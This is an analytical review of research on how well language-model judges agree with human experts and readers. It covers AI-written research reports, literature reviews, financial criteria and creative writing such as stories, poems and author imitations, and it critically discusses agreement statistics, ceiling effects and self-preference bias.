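The benchmark agreed with the experts more closely on the ranking of systems (Kendall correlation 0.40) than on comparisons of individual reports (0.25). Much of the disagreement about systems concerned Elicit, which the benchmark ranked second and the experts fifth. Without Elicit, the system-level correlation rises to 0.70. Hwang and colleagues converted all the reports to one format, which they suggest made Elicit's less appealing to the experts. That is plausible, but removing the system with the largest disagreement would raise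 the correlation whatever the cause.

### Judging each measure separately

An expert may prefer a report for its citations even though it covers fewer necessary points. The benchmark can therefore measure recall well even if its recall scores don't closely match experts' overall preferences. To test the measures themselves, Hwang and colleagues ran two smaller studies in which experts judged each measure before ranking the reports.

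In the first study, the four computer scientists each judged reports on five benchmark questions in or near their own fields. In the second, all five experts wrote five questions each on subjects they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. The table shows the percentage of report pairs on which the benchmark's verdict matched the expert's.

| Benchmark's measure | In or near field: expert's overall preference | In or near field: expert's verdict on the same measure | Own questions: expert's overall preference | Own questions: expert's verdict on the same measure |
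|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0 | 58.3 | 25.3 | 60.0 |
| Answer relevance | 31.7 | 43.3 | 22.7 | 54.7 |
| Citation precision | 53.3 | 50.0 | 49.3 | 50.7 |
| Citation recall | 43.3 | 63.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Average of all four | 65.0 | 66.7 | 57.3 | 58.7 |

Asking experts directly about recall more than doubled their agreement with the benchmark's recall scores. Agreement on relevance and citation recall also rose, while agreement on citation precision hardly changed.

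The benchmark's average score matched experts' overall preferences 65.0% of the time when the experts had chosen questions from the benchmark, but 57.3% when they had written their own. The Kendall correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.25. Hwang and colleagues conclude that a model judge resembles a researcher with general knowledge of the field more than a specialist in the exact subject.

The evidence for this is thin. The two studies contain only 60 and 75 pairs, so a gap of eight points could easily arise by chance. The studies also used different questions, and one replaced Elicit with another system. On relevance, the percentage agreement was higher when experts judged answers to their own questions.

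### Leniency towards unsupported claims

In these two studies, the experts chose which claims to check, so they and the judge often assessed different ones. In a follow-up by Hwang and colleagues, 15 AI researchers used excerpts from the cited sources to assess 80 claims that the judge had also assessed. The researchers were to call a claim fully supported only if the sources supported every part of it.

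The researchers' verdicts on full support matched the judge's for 69% of the claims, and their verdicts on individual citations matched for 75%. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge had called a claim fully supported and the researcher had not.

By the researchers' standard, then, the judge wrongly accepted about 26% of the claims (0.31 × 0.85) and wrongly rejected about 5%. Its figure for citation recall would be roughly 22 points too high. The ranking of systems could also be wrong, because a system that often cites relevant papers supporting only half of what it says would have its score inflated more than a careful one would.

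VeriScore, the claim checker tested on biographies, made the opposite error and rejected many supported claims. Differences in the evidence may explain this. VeriScore gives its judge only short search extracts, while ScholarQA-CS2's judge gets excerpts supplied by the system that wrote the report. Those excerpts are likely to resemble the claim even where they don't fully support it.

Some of the disagreement came from unclear writing, since the researchers often found Elicit's claims confusing. Without them, agreement on full support rose to 75%.

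### Literature reviews by people and models

The six systems in the ScholarQA-CS2 study were all AI, but in *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) included reviews written by people. They took topics from highly cited surveys of AI research and recruited 105 people who had written AI papers, matching each to familiar topics. These experts saw two drafts side by side, in random order and without the writers' names. They picked the better draft on coverage, support for claims, structure, suggestions for research, and overall value as a starting point for a literature review. They could also call a tie or reject both drafts.

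The experts clearly preferred the human drafts. In the 904 comparisons between an AI draft and a human draft that produced a winner, the AI draft won only 208 times (23.0%). The experts drew on knowledge of their fields. For example, in a comparison of two AI drafts, one expert preferred Grok 4's review of the brain's dopamine system to Claude Opus 4.5's, partly because Claude's did not explain that the field has no unified account of the circuit.

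Zhao and colleagues then had a model, Qwen3 235B, judge 500 of the comparisons. They converted both sets of verdicts into Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess on which a 400-point lead means winning about ten times as often as losing.

| Writer | Coverage, experts | Coverage, judge | Overall value, experts | Overall value, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1787 | 378 | 1669 | 310 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1633 | 2439 | 1449 | 2490 |
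| Sonar Deep Research | 1176 | 2012 | 1286 | 2096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1129 | 1163 | 1136 | 1068 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 863 | 1320 | 1117 | 1370 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 882 | 802 | 874 | 761 |
| Qwen3 235B | 759 | 848 | 836 | 923 |
| Grok 4 | 887 | 575 | 799 | 521 |
| GLM 4.6 | 437 | 293 | 434 | 251 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 446 | 129 | 400 | 165 |

Based on the experts' ratings of overall value, a human draft would beat one by GPT-5.2 nearly four times in five, but based on the judge's ratings it would almost never win. Inconsistency among the experts can't explain this disagreement, because they agreed with each other on overall value 86.1% of the time. The judge agreed with them 60.6% of the time.

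Zhao and colleagues compared the judge's ranking with the experts' and report Spearman correlations of 0.552 for coverage, 0.467 for overall value and 0.430 for research suggestions. They conclude that the judge is moderately good at assessing which papers a review includes, but poor at assessing how well it synthesises them.

The ratings in the table suggest a different explanation: the judge's main failure was with human writing, whichever quality it was judging. It ranked the human drafts eighth of ten on both coverage and overall value. Correlations calculated from the table, which differ from the reported ones, are 0.50 for coverage and 0.64 for overall value. They rise to 0.78 and 0.97 without the human drafts, so the judge ranked the nine AI systems on overall value almost exactly as the experts did.

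Zhao and colleagues suggest that the judge mistakes the fluency typical of models for quality. Simple self-preference wouldn't explain the result, because Qwen3 ranked its own drafts only fifth. A preference shared by several models is more likely, since DeepSeek-V3.2, from another company, agreed with Qwen3 on about 75% of comparisons. The experts may also have been biased, since hiding the writers' names doesn't stop a reader from recognising human prose and favouring it.

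Stronger judges agreed with the experts much more closely when given the same simple instructions. The correlation with the experts' ranking of overall value was 0.77 for GPT-5.4 and 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With ten writers, a judge that ranked the human drafts eighth when the experts ranked them first could not exceed a correlation of 0.66, so these two judges must have ranked the human drafts higher than Qwen3 did.

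Adding examples to the judge's instructions also helped. The researchers' method, LitJudge, shows the judge similar comparisons and the experts' verdicts on them, along with good research suggestions from human drafts. This raised the correlation on overall value to 0.79 for Qwen3, 0.95 for GPT-5.4 and 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same number of randomly chosen examples raised Qwen3's to only 0.63. LitJudge may have taught the judges what experts value, but because all the sample suggestions came from people, it may also have taught them to recognise human writing and rate it more highly.

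### Insights that specialists already had

A model judge can also overrate analysis that contains nothing new to specialists. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* (2026), a study from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, compared two ways of having a model analyse a collection of 758 documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy. One used a single prompt, and the other used a series of prompts to make the model uncover hidden assumptions, look for what was missing, find patterns and challenge its own conclusions.

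Claude Opus 4.6 scored the series of prompts 15.6% to 32.0% higher, and the other two model judges, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5, also scored it higher in every field. The preference held without a rubric, when models from two companies picked the structured analysis as the better one 96.2% of the time.

Four specialists judged the analyses without knowing which method had produced each. Two preferred the single prompt's output because it was more concrete and more careful with facts. One preferred the structured analysis for its depth, and one saw no meaningful difference.

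The judges had praised the structured analysis most for exposing hidden assumptions. The specialists who preferred the simpler version thought these assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field. A hand surgeon would gain little from reading them, but a newcomer might find them the most useful part of the analysis.

Four people are too few to establish what specialists in general prefer, and a split of two, one and one is compatible with a modest preference either way. But the split is strong evidence that specialists don't prefer the structured analysis as consistently as the models do. If specialists chose it 96% of the time, as the models did, the chance of only one in four choosing it would be well below 1%.

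### Studies in which judges matched specialists

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, obtained a much better result from a model judge. Their method generates unusual research ideas, which an automated system then tested in small experiments and wrote up as reports. To check their judge, GPT-5.5, they recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and expertise in computer science or AI. Each person compared one pair of reports, and five people judged each of the ten pairs.

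The judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. It also matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs. The 68% is close to the best possible result, since the experts' disagreement would limit any judge to about 70% if they split in the same proportion on every pair.

However, ten pairs are too few to show that the judge is better than a typical expert. The 95% confidence interval for its agreement runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%.

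In *FinResearchBench II*, a larger study from finance, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected reports by ten research products on 104 questions from users of a financial service. Language models turned the reports into 14,450 yes-or-no criteria, each specific to one question. Three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, and three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) then judged a sample of 4,052 items, each pairing one criterion with one report.

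A model and an analyst agreed on 84.8% of items on average, with a kappa of 0.69. Two analysts agreed on 81.1%, with a kappa of 0.62. These rates are comparable because both measure agreement between individual judges. The models' majority verdict matched the analysts' majority verdict on 90.4% of items.

Luan and colleagues used this result to justify removing people from the next stage. They kept a criterion only if all three models agreed about it for all ten reports, which eliminated about three-quarters of the criteria. They then dropped any remaining criteria that failed to separate the products. On the 2,600 criteria left, 18% of the original set, Kimi ranked first among the products and Perplexity last.

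The models agree almost by definition on the criteria that remain, but those criteria may not capture what makes a financial report good. The analysts only judged whether reports met criteria that models had written, not which criteria mattered or which reports they would rather use. An important question about a company's prospects might be dropped because the models disagreed on whether one report had answered it.

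*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested both the single criteria and the total scores. Each criterion asks whether a report covers a particular relationship between two topics, taken from Wikipedia. On 3,695 of these decisions, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F1 of 0.89 against human-reviewed labels, averaged over covered and uncovered relationships. F1 fell to 0.81 when "partly covered" was a third option.

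Three experts separately rated 72 AI-written reports for breadth, depth and overall quality. The benchmark's scores, which depend on both how many topics a report covers and how far it follows a chain of related topics, had Kendall correlations of 0.70 to 0.75 with the experts' average ratings. For overall quality, the benchmark's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.60 for a count of the criteria each report met. Decisions about individual criteria can therefore add up to a judgement close to the experts', but how researchers combine them makes a considerable difference.

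### Why the results differ

The table compares the agreement figures. It includes two further results from Hwang and colleagues, who recalculated agreement for the two top systems closest in quality and for the two systems that differed most. The percentages aren't strictly comparable because the studies treated ties differently.

| Study | What judges decided | Human-written texts | Judge with expert | Expert with expert |
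|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues, all six systems | Better report | No | 51.6% | 55.0% |
| Hwang and colleagues, two similar systems | Better report | No | 43.4% | 55.3% |
| Hwang and colleagues, two very different systems | Better report | No | 83.7% | 73.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Better review overall | Yes | 60.6% | 86.1% |
| Artiles and colleagues | Better report | No | 68% | 58% |
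| Luan and colleagues | Yes-or-no criterion | No | 84.8% | 81.1% |

Changing only the systems being compared can reverse the conclusion about whether a model judge matches experts. With the same judge and the same experts, the judge agreed with experts less often than the experts agreed with each other when the reports were similar in quality, but more often when one system was clearly better. A developer choosing between two versions of a strong agent is comparing reports of similar quality, so high agreement on a varied set of systems is a poor guide to how well the judge would do.

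Narrow criteria also help, because people and models can both judge whether a report gives a company's latest profit more easily than whether it is the better report. Specialists don't always disagree on broad questions, though. Their highest rate of agreement on an overall preference comes from LitReview Arena. In that study, the judge's disadvantage relative to experts depended on the question. On support for claims, experts agreed with each other 55.6% of the time and with the judge 55.4%. On research suggestions, the judge agreed with experts more often than they agreed with each other (62.0% against 55.6%).

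Human-written texts are the most likely reason for the reversal in LitReview Arena, since the same judge ranked the AI systems well. In *Wiki Live Challenge*, however, a Gemini judge preferred Wikipedia's human-written articles to the agents' in most of its comparisons. That judge was a different model and applied specific writing criteria, and either difference could explain the better result. Having the same judge compare the same reviews with and without such criteria could separate the two explanations.

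### Asking whether a judge's reasons are reasonable

Some researchers validate a judge by showing people its verdicts and asking for approval. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Tale of Two Graphs* for the judge they had used to evaluate their research agent, DualGraph. They took ten reports, five by DualGraph and five by OpenAI's agent, which the judge had scored on 254 criteria in all. Five people with research experience read the reports and the judge's scores and reasoning, and marked each score with its reasoning as "reasonable" or "unreasonable". They chose "reasonable" 97.5% of the time.

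This result looks far better than the 51.6% agreement on ScholarQA-CS2, but the test is much easier to pass because several different scores can be reasonable for the same report. A reader who would have given a report a six for depth may still accept a seven with a sensible explanation. A judge that gave every long report an extra point could therefore have its scores accepted nearly every time and still rank the systems wrongly. Small differences matter here because DualGraph scored 53.08 overall on the benchmark and its closest rival, Google's agent, scored 52.54.

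The judge's explanation also affects what the reader checks. If it lists a report's discussion of costs as a strength, the reader can check that the discussion is there, but may not notice that the report ignores an important objection. A person who scores the report before seeing the explanation has to decide what to look for, and may find the omission. Comparing that score with the judge's would then reveal a difference that might be missed if the person were only asked to approve the judge's score.

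Hwang and colleagues give evidence of how large this effect can be. They went back to experts who had already marked irrelevant passages in reports and showed them 151 cases where the model judge had disagreed with them, along with its reasoning where available. The experts could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective and accept the judge's answer as viable. They kept their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time. Experts judging questions near their field switched more often than those judging questions they had written themselves.

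Some of these changes of mind were probably corrections. But the experts, working independently, had disagreed with the judge in all 151 cases, and after seeing the judge's answer, they found it at least acceptable in more than four-fifths of them.

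## Short stories: readers' ratings against a model's ratings

Claim checking is of little use for fiction, so researchers usually compare ratings. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi collected ratings of the same 200 stories from people and from a model judge. The readers saw little difference between human-written and model-written stories, but the judge scored the model-written ones higher on every quality it rated.

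### Two hundred stories

Half of the stories came from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post story ideas for others to write up. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 wrote the other half, 20 stories each. They were given different prompts from the same forum and told to write 200 to 500 words.

The readers were 115 volunteers, including professors, students and people outside universities. Nearly two-thirds had a degree, and 105 were native Italian speakers. They gave 441 sets of ratings, or about two per story. The model judge was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Neither the readers nor the model was told who had written each story. Both rated the stories from 1 to 5 for overall creativity and for ten related qualities, including surprise (unexpected turns), elaboration (richness of detail) and authenticity (a genuine, personal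 voice). The table shows average ratings for seven of these 11 measures.

| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
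| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |

The readers' ratings of the human and AI stories differed significantly only for elaboration and authenticity, both in favour of the AI stories, while the judge's differed significantly for all 11 qualities. But on creativity, the judge's gap of 0.10 points was no larger than the readers' gap of 0.11. The judge's gap was significant because its scores hardly varied, whereas the readers' scores varied so much that the true gap could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.14 points in favour of the human stories to 0.36 in favour of the AI ones. Novelty gives clearer evidence of a bias, with a gap of 0.70 for the judge and 0.15 for the readers. So does surprise, for which the readers rated the human stories slightly higher.

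Translation may have affected the comparison, since readers could choose English or Italian. The models translated their own stories, and Gemini 3 Pro translated the human ones, so anyone who read a human story in Italian read Gemini's wording. The translation could have smoothed over clumsy writing and made the human and AI stories harder to tell apart. If the judge model read the English originals, part of its preference for the AI stories could reflect real mistakes in the forum posts.

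### Scores at the ceiling

The judge gave every AI story 5.00, the highest possible score, for creativity and five other qualities. Because a better story couldn't score higher (a ceiling effect), the creativity scores can't show which of the five models wrote best, and they may understate how strongly the judge preferred AI stories.

The instructions probably contributed, because they called for a 5 when a story showed clear, strong evidence of a quality. A competent story can show clear evidence of imagination without being exceptionally imaginative. The judge also received each story without its prompt, although usefulness was defined as how well a story fits its prompt. This may be why the judge's usefulness scores were the lowest.

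Identical scores can't be ranked, so Tutone and colleagues compared the judge's ranking with the readers' on the human-written stories only. The Kendall correlation for surprise was 0.01, so the judge's scores gave almost no indication of how surprising readers found a story. The correlation was 0.23 for creativity and 0.31 for elaboration, which was the highest.

Some of this disagreement must be noise, because only two readers rated each story. The highest possible correlation would be 0.82 if the variance in readers' ratings of one story equals the variance in true quality across stories, and 0.58 if it is four times as large. Noise would explain the contrast between surprise and elaboration only if readers agreed much less about surprise. More likely, the contrast arises because detail is visible on the page, while whether a twist is surprising depends on what the reader expected.

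### What "creative" seemed to mean

Readers who found a story creative also tended to find it novel, original, surprising, valuable, effective and authentic. The model's creativity scores were most closely related to its scores for elaboration and not significantly related to its scores for surprise. Tutone and colleagues conclude that the model relied on surface features, while readers responded to the story's effect.

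However, readers rated all 11 qualities of a story together, so a general liking for it could raise every rating, while the judge rated each quality separately, without seeing its other scores. The researchers chose separate scoring because the judge's scores for different qualities were closely correlated when it gave them all at once. Readers' ratings might also have been less closely correlated if different people had rated each quality. The judge's creativity scores varied only among the human stories, and only slightly, so its apparent criteria for creativity are inferred from the few stories it marked down.

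### Formulas for creativity

The researchers also tested formulas that people use to measure creativity. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a text of N words, where p is the probability the model gave each word after reading the words before it,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p )

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Following "the keeper lit the" with "piano" would give a higher perplexity than following it with "lamp".

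Lexical diversity measures the variety of a story's vocabulary. The version here divides the number of different words by the number expected in a random selection of the same length, so that long stories aren't penalised for repeating words. The Creativity Index measures how much of a story's wording doesn't appear in a huge collection of web text. For each length L from 5 to 12 words, it takes the share of the story's words that don't belong to any matching sequence of at least L words. It then adds up the eight shares, so a story assembled from stock phrases would score low.

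None of these formulas correlated strongly with the readers' ratings. The highest correlation was 0.29, between repetitive sentence structure and elaboration. The Creativity Index had a correlation of 0.07 with creativity. Perplexity's strongest correlation was −0.23, with effectiveness, so readers tended to rate predictable stories as slightly more effective. Lexical diversity had weak negative correlations that weren't statistically significant.

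Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) give a likely reason in *Death of the Novel(ty)*. They asked 26 professional writers to mark whether expressions in short passages of fiction were novel, and whether they made sense alone and in context. An expression counted as creative if it was novel and made sense both ways. The writers were more likely to find an expression creative if its word sequences were more unusual. Yet about 91% of their judgements on the most unusual quarter of expressions were that they weren't creative. A high figure is to be expected, though, because the writers marked only 7% of all expressions as novel.

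One writer praised "Even when you're here, you're not here" for conveying the narrator's emotional distance, though its words and their order are ordinary. GPT-5 described blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which is highly unusual but doesn't make sense in context. A formula that counts rare word sequences would still score GPT-5's phrase higher.

### Earlier results with expert readers

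Earlier studies that used expert readers found much larger differences between human and AI stories. For the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Art or Artifice?*, asked eight people who taught, studied or practised creative writing how they would assess a story. The researchers grouped the 126 suggestions into 14 yes-or-no tests under four headings from an older psychological test of creative thinking:

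- Fluency has five tests: pacing, the balance of scenes and summary, literary language, the ending and coherence.
- Flexibility has three: convincing perspectives, emotional range, and turns that are both surprising and appropriate.
- Originality has three: the idea, the absence of clichés and the form.
- Elaboration has three: a believable setting, developed characters and meaning beneath the surface.

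Ten other experts then applied the tests to 48 stories. Twelve were from *The New Yorker*, and ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote 12 from one-sentence summaries of the same plots. Three experts judged each story. The professional stories passed 84.7% of the tests, compared with 30% for Claude's and 9% for ChatGPT's. The experts agreed moderately on individual tests (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.41) and more closely on how many tests a story passed (a correlation of 0.69). When the researchers had language models apply the same tests, their results had almost no correlation with the experts'.

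The difference between the 2023 and 2026 results doesn't establish that models caught up with people, because the human stories and the judges also changed. The stories went from *The New Yorker*, which publishes writers such as Haruki Murakami and Annie Ernaux, to WritingPrompts, where anyone can post. The judges went from experts to mostly general readers.

*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) compared models with ordinary writers. It asked 60 people and 60 models for stories of up to five sentences containing three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Two psychology graduate students with creative-writing experience and three models (Claude, Gemini and GPT-4) rated all 431 usable stories. General readers rated 273 of them, with five ratings per story.

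The table gives average creativity ratings, from 1 to 5, and two results from a calculation that estimates how closely the ratings followed several computed measures. For these two results, a positive number means ratings rose with the measure when the other measures stayed the same.

| Judges | Human stories | AI stories | Difference from other stories on the same words | Number of different words |
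|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| General readers | 2.45 | 3.65 | −0.32 | 0.37 |
| Models | 2.41 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 0.42 |

The experts clearly preferred the human stories, and they rated a story higher the more it differed from the others. General readers and models rated the AI stories higher, and their ratings seemed to rise with the size of a story's vocabulary.

### Why a formula worked in one study and not the other

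Ismayilzada and colleagues found a formula that tracked expert ratings, while Tutone and colleagues found none that tracked readers' ratings. One reason is that the formulas measured different things. Ismayilzada and colleagues' formula compared a story with others on the same subject, and the models' stories often resembled each other. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in them, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human stories. Tutone and colleagues' formulas measured variety within a story or how rare its phrases were compared with the web, so none would lower a story's score for resembling stories by four other models.

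The experts read all 431 stories, while the general readers rated about 14 each, so the experts could also notice repetition more easily. A plot about a magical letter might seem inventive the first time and tired the twentieth. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from how many stories the judges had read, as well as from their training.

But the strong result for experts may partly reflect their preference for human stories. The calculation pooled human and AI stories without accounting for who wrote them. Human stories differed more from one another, so any judge who preferred human writing would seem to reward difference. Although the stories carried no names, the experts identified the author as human or AI 94% of the time, and they could have marked down stories they recognised as AI. In the later study, readers rated human and AI stories about equally, so a preference for human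 stories could not have produced a correlation. Calculating the experts' results separately for human and AI stories would show how much of the correlation remains.

Comparing a text with others on its subject also worked in a study of 200 short Persian literary texts, many only a sentence long. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, measured originality partly by how unusual a text was for its topic, and used other simple word-based measures for fluency and elaboration. These measures matched the ratings of five people about as well as the best of seven model judges did. On the human-written texts, the model judges' average correlation with people's ratings was 0.40 for originality, but only 0.20 for emotion and 0.07 for attractiveness.

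### Is less predictable fiction better?

The readers' slight preference for predictable stories seems to conflict with a February 2026 finding. In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) gave 28 models the beginnings of professional stories and compared each author's next sentence with the model's. The model's average surprisal per word (the logarithm of perplexity) was typically two to four times as high for the author's sentence.

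The method itself produces part of this gap, because a model writes by choosing words to which it assigns a high probability. Sui therefore relied mainly on a measure of how much the story so far helps a model predict the next sentence. The earlier text helped considerably more with the models' sentences than with the authors', so the models' sentences followed more predictably from the story.

This shows that professional fiction is less predictable than AI fiction, but not that the least predictable stories in a collection are the best. To test whether they are, Sui used quality scores from a reward model trained on experts' preferences, with no new ratings by readers. The average correlation between unpredictability and quality was 0.07 for the authors' text and 0.11 for the models' text. In about a third of the combinations of model and story collection, the scores for the authors' text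 rose as unpredictability increased, then fell once it passed a high level.

Both findings are weak, because a correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1% of the variation in quality and one of −0.23 for about 5%. The two collections also contain different kinds of stories. Unpredictable wording in an edited *New Yorker* story is probably deliberate, but in a forum post it may come from a misspelling or an abrupt change of subject. A good metaphor and a mistake can both raise perplexity, so perplexity could rise with quality in one collection and fall in the other.

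### Recognition and predictability as causes of self-preference

Tutone and colleagues describe their judge's preference for AI stories as self-preference, but the judge, Llama, had written none of them. A judge can also favour text that resembles its own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which examines whether judges favour models from their own family, cites earlier evidence that judges favour models that behave like them. Researchers have proposed two main causes of self-preference, and only one applies easily to a judge rating other models' work.

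Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that models favour their own writing because they recognise it. They tested this on news summaries written by people, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Without special training, GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries, using examples from 500 articles, and both exceeded 90% accuracy. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or counting vowels, followed the same trend.

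The training doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, because a model that has learned to choose its own summary when asked who wrote it may keep choosing it when asked which is better. Another experiment avoids this problem by labelling each summary with its source and then swapping the labels. On one of two news collections, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to the summary labelled as their own, which the other model or person had written. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the other collection, or for Llama 2.

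The competing explanation is that models favour predictable text, and their own text is especially predictable to them. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared models' choices with users' votes on pairs of chat answers. GPT-4 agreed with users 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. The researchers measure the bias as the difference between these rates, 0.52.

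That figure is probably too high. Users had preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so the exceptions may include many close calls and careless votes, on which even an unbiased judge would often disagree with users. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) raises a related problem with measuring self-preference by comparing scores. A strong model may score its own answers higher because they are better, so the paper proposes comparing the judge's scores with separate estimates of quality.

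To test whether predictability explained the bias, Wataoka and colleagues grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Most of the models they could test chose the more predictable answer more often than users did, and for most of them it made little difference whether the judge had written that answer. But the researchers couldn't test this explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because they couldn't measure its perplexity.

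Two studies support recognition as the explanation for why model judges favour their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still favoured their own answers when the comparison included only the most predictable quarter of answers. The effect was clear on programming tasks and very small on health questions. Self-preference was stronger for answers that the judges recognised as their own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges gave their own texts an average of 5.16 when the texts were labelled as theirs and 4.60 when they were labelled as coming from another source. Predictability didn't appear to matter much once the researchers had accounted for quality and for how strict each judge was.

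For the short stories, though, predictability is the easier explanation, since the judge had written none of them and saw no labels. Its scores for all 11 qualities fell as perplexity rose. The relation was strongest for novelty and originality, so the judge tended to give higher originality scores to stories whose wording was easier to predict. A similar relation appeared among the human stories alone, so it isn't only a side effect of the preference for AI writing. But polished prose is often more predictable than careless prose, so the scores may reflect polish instead. Comparing stories that readers considered equally polished but that differed in perplexity would separate the effects of polish and predictability.

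### Poems ranked in groups

Model judges have done much better at ranking poems. In *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025) based their method on the Consensual Assessment Technique, in which experts independently rate creative works by their own standards. They used Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o in place of the experts. The 90 poems came from an earlier study: 30 from the leading magazine *Poetry*, 30 from smaller paying magazines, and 30 that had received no positive comments on a beginners' website. The researchers used the place of publication as the measure of quality.

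General readers in the earlier study had done poorly by this standard. Their quality ratings correlated with it at −0.33, so they tended to prefer the beginners' poems. Their highest correlation was 0.38, for novelty.

When the models placed each poem separately into one of the three groups, Claude scored 0.57 and GPT-4o 0.62. The researchers then gave them 15 poems at a time, five from each group, and asked them to rank the poems from best to worst. After 100 rankings of different selections, the poems' average positions correlated with place of publication at 0.87 for Claude and 0.82 for GPT-4o. Ranking prevents a judge from giving every poem a 5. The instructions also required the model to give the best poem in each set a 5 and the worst a 1.

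The result is less convincing than these correlations suggest. The prompts asked for each poem's author and title beside its score, so the models apparently had the names and could have recognised established poets. The Consensual Assessment Technique requires that judges not know who made a work. Poems from *Poetry* may also have been in the models' training data.

The models' rankings also suggest that they weren't applying the stated criteria. The researchers asked them to rank the poems by how different they were from other poems, and separately by how similar they were. A poem near the top of one ranking should be near the bottom of the other, but Claude placed the *Poetry* poems highest in both. It seems to have ranked them by a general impression of quality, or by reputation, both times.

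### Finding novel expressions

Saakyan and colleagues gave GPT-5 passages of fiction and had it list the novel expressions, a task they had also given to professional writers. Its lists had an F1 of about 0.41 against the writers', compared with 0.10 for expressions picked at random. It was much worse at finding expressions that didn't fit their context, with an F1 of about 0.14.

They then applied GPT-5 to pairs of passages, one by a trained writer and one by a model, that other expert writers had already compared. The experts tended to prefer the passage in which GPT-5 found more novel expressions for its length. These counts predicted the experts' preferences slightly better than the Creativity Index did, though the difference was too small to be certain. GPT-5's lists of poorly fitting expressions didn't predict the experts' preferences.

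## Imitations of well-known authors: trained writers against general readers

In some comparisons of expert and general readers, the experts read far more of the stories, so training alone may not explain why the two groups disagreed. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, gave both groups the same pairs of texts, in which a trained writer and a language model had imitated the same well-known author. When the models worked from a prompt alone, experts mostly preferred the human imitations, while general readers tended to prefer the AI ones. When a model was further trained on an author's books, both groups preferred its imitations. Anyone testing a model judge on such texts would first have to decide which readers it should agree with.

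### Writing and judging the imitations

Five PhD students in English literature helped to choose 50 authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Virginia Woolf. For each author, they picked 20 sample passages and wrote a description of the style. Three writers per author then used a summary of one further passage to write up to 450 words with the same content in the author's style. There were 28 writers in total, nearly all of them students or graduates of leading American creative-writing programmes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, received the same material as a prompt.

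The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a chosen set of texts. They bought the books of 30 living authors from the list, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each passage. They then trained a separate version of the model for each author to turn such descriptions back into the author's prose. They left the passage that everyone had to imitate out of the training data.

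The 28 writers also served as the expert readers, though none of them judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college graduates from the United States and Britain, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Three experts and about 20 general readers judged each pair without knowing who or what had written the excerpts. In some comparisons, they chose the better-written excerpt. In others, they also saw the original passage and chose the excerpt closer to its style.

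The design gave the fine-tuned model some advantages. It was trained on an author's complete works, while the human writers had 20 passages. GPT-4o then corrected grammar, awkward phrasing and inconsistencies in the model's output, and the researchers describe no such editing of the human texts. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper on the same experiment, reprints a human imitation of Marilynne Robinson in which the narrator wants to "put a status out there", apparently a mistake for "statue".

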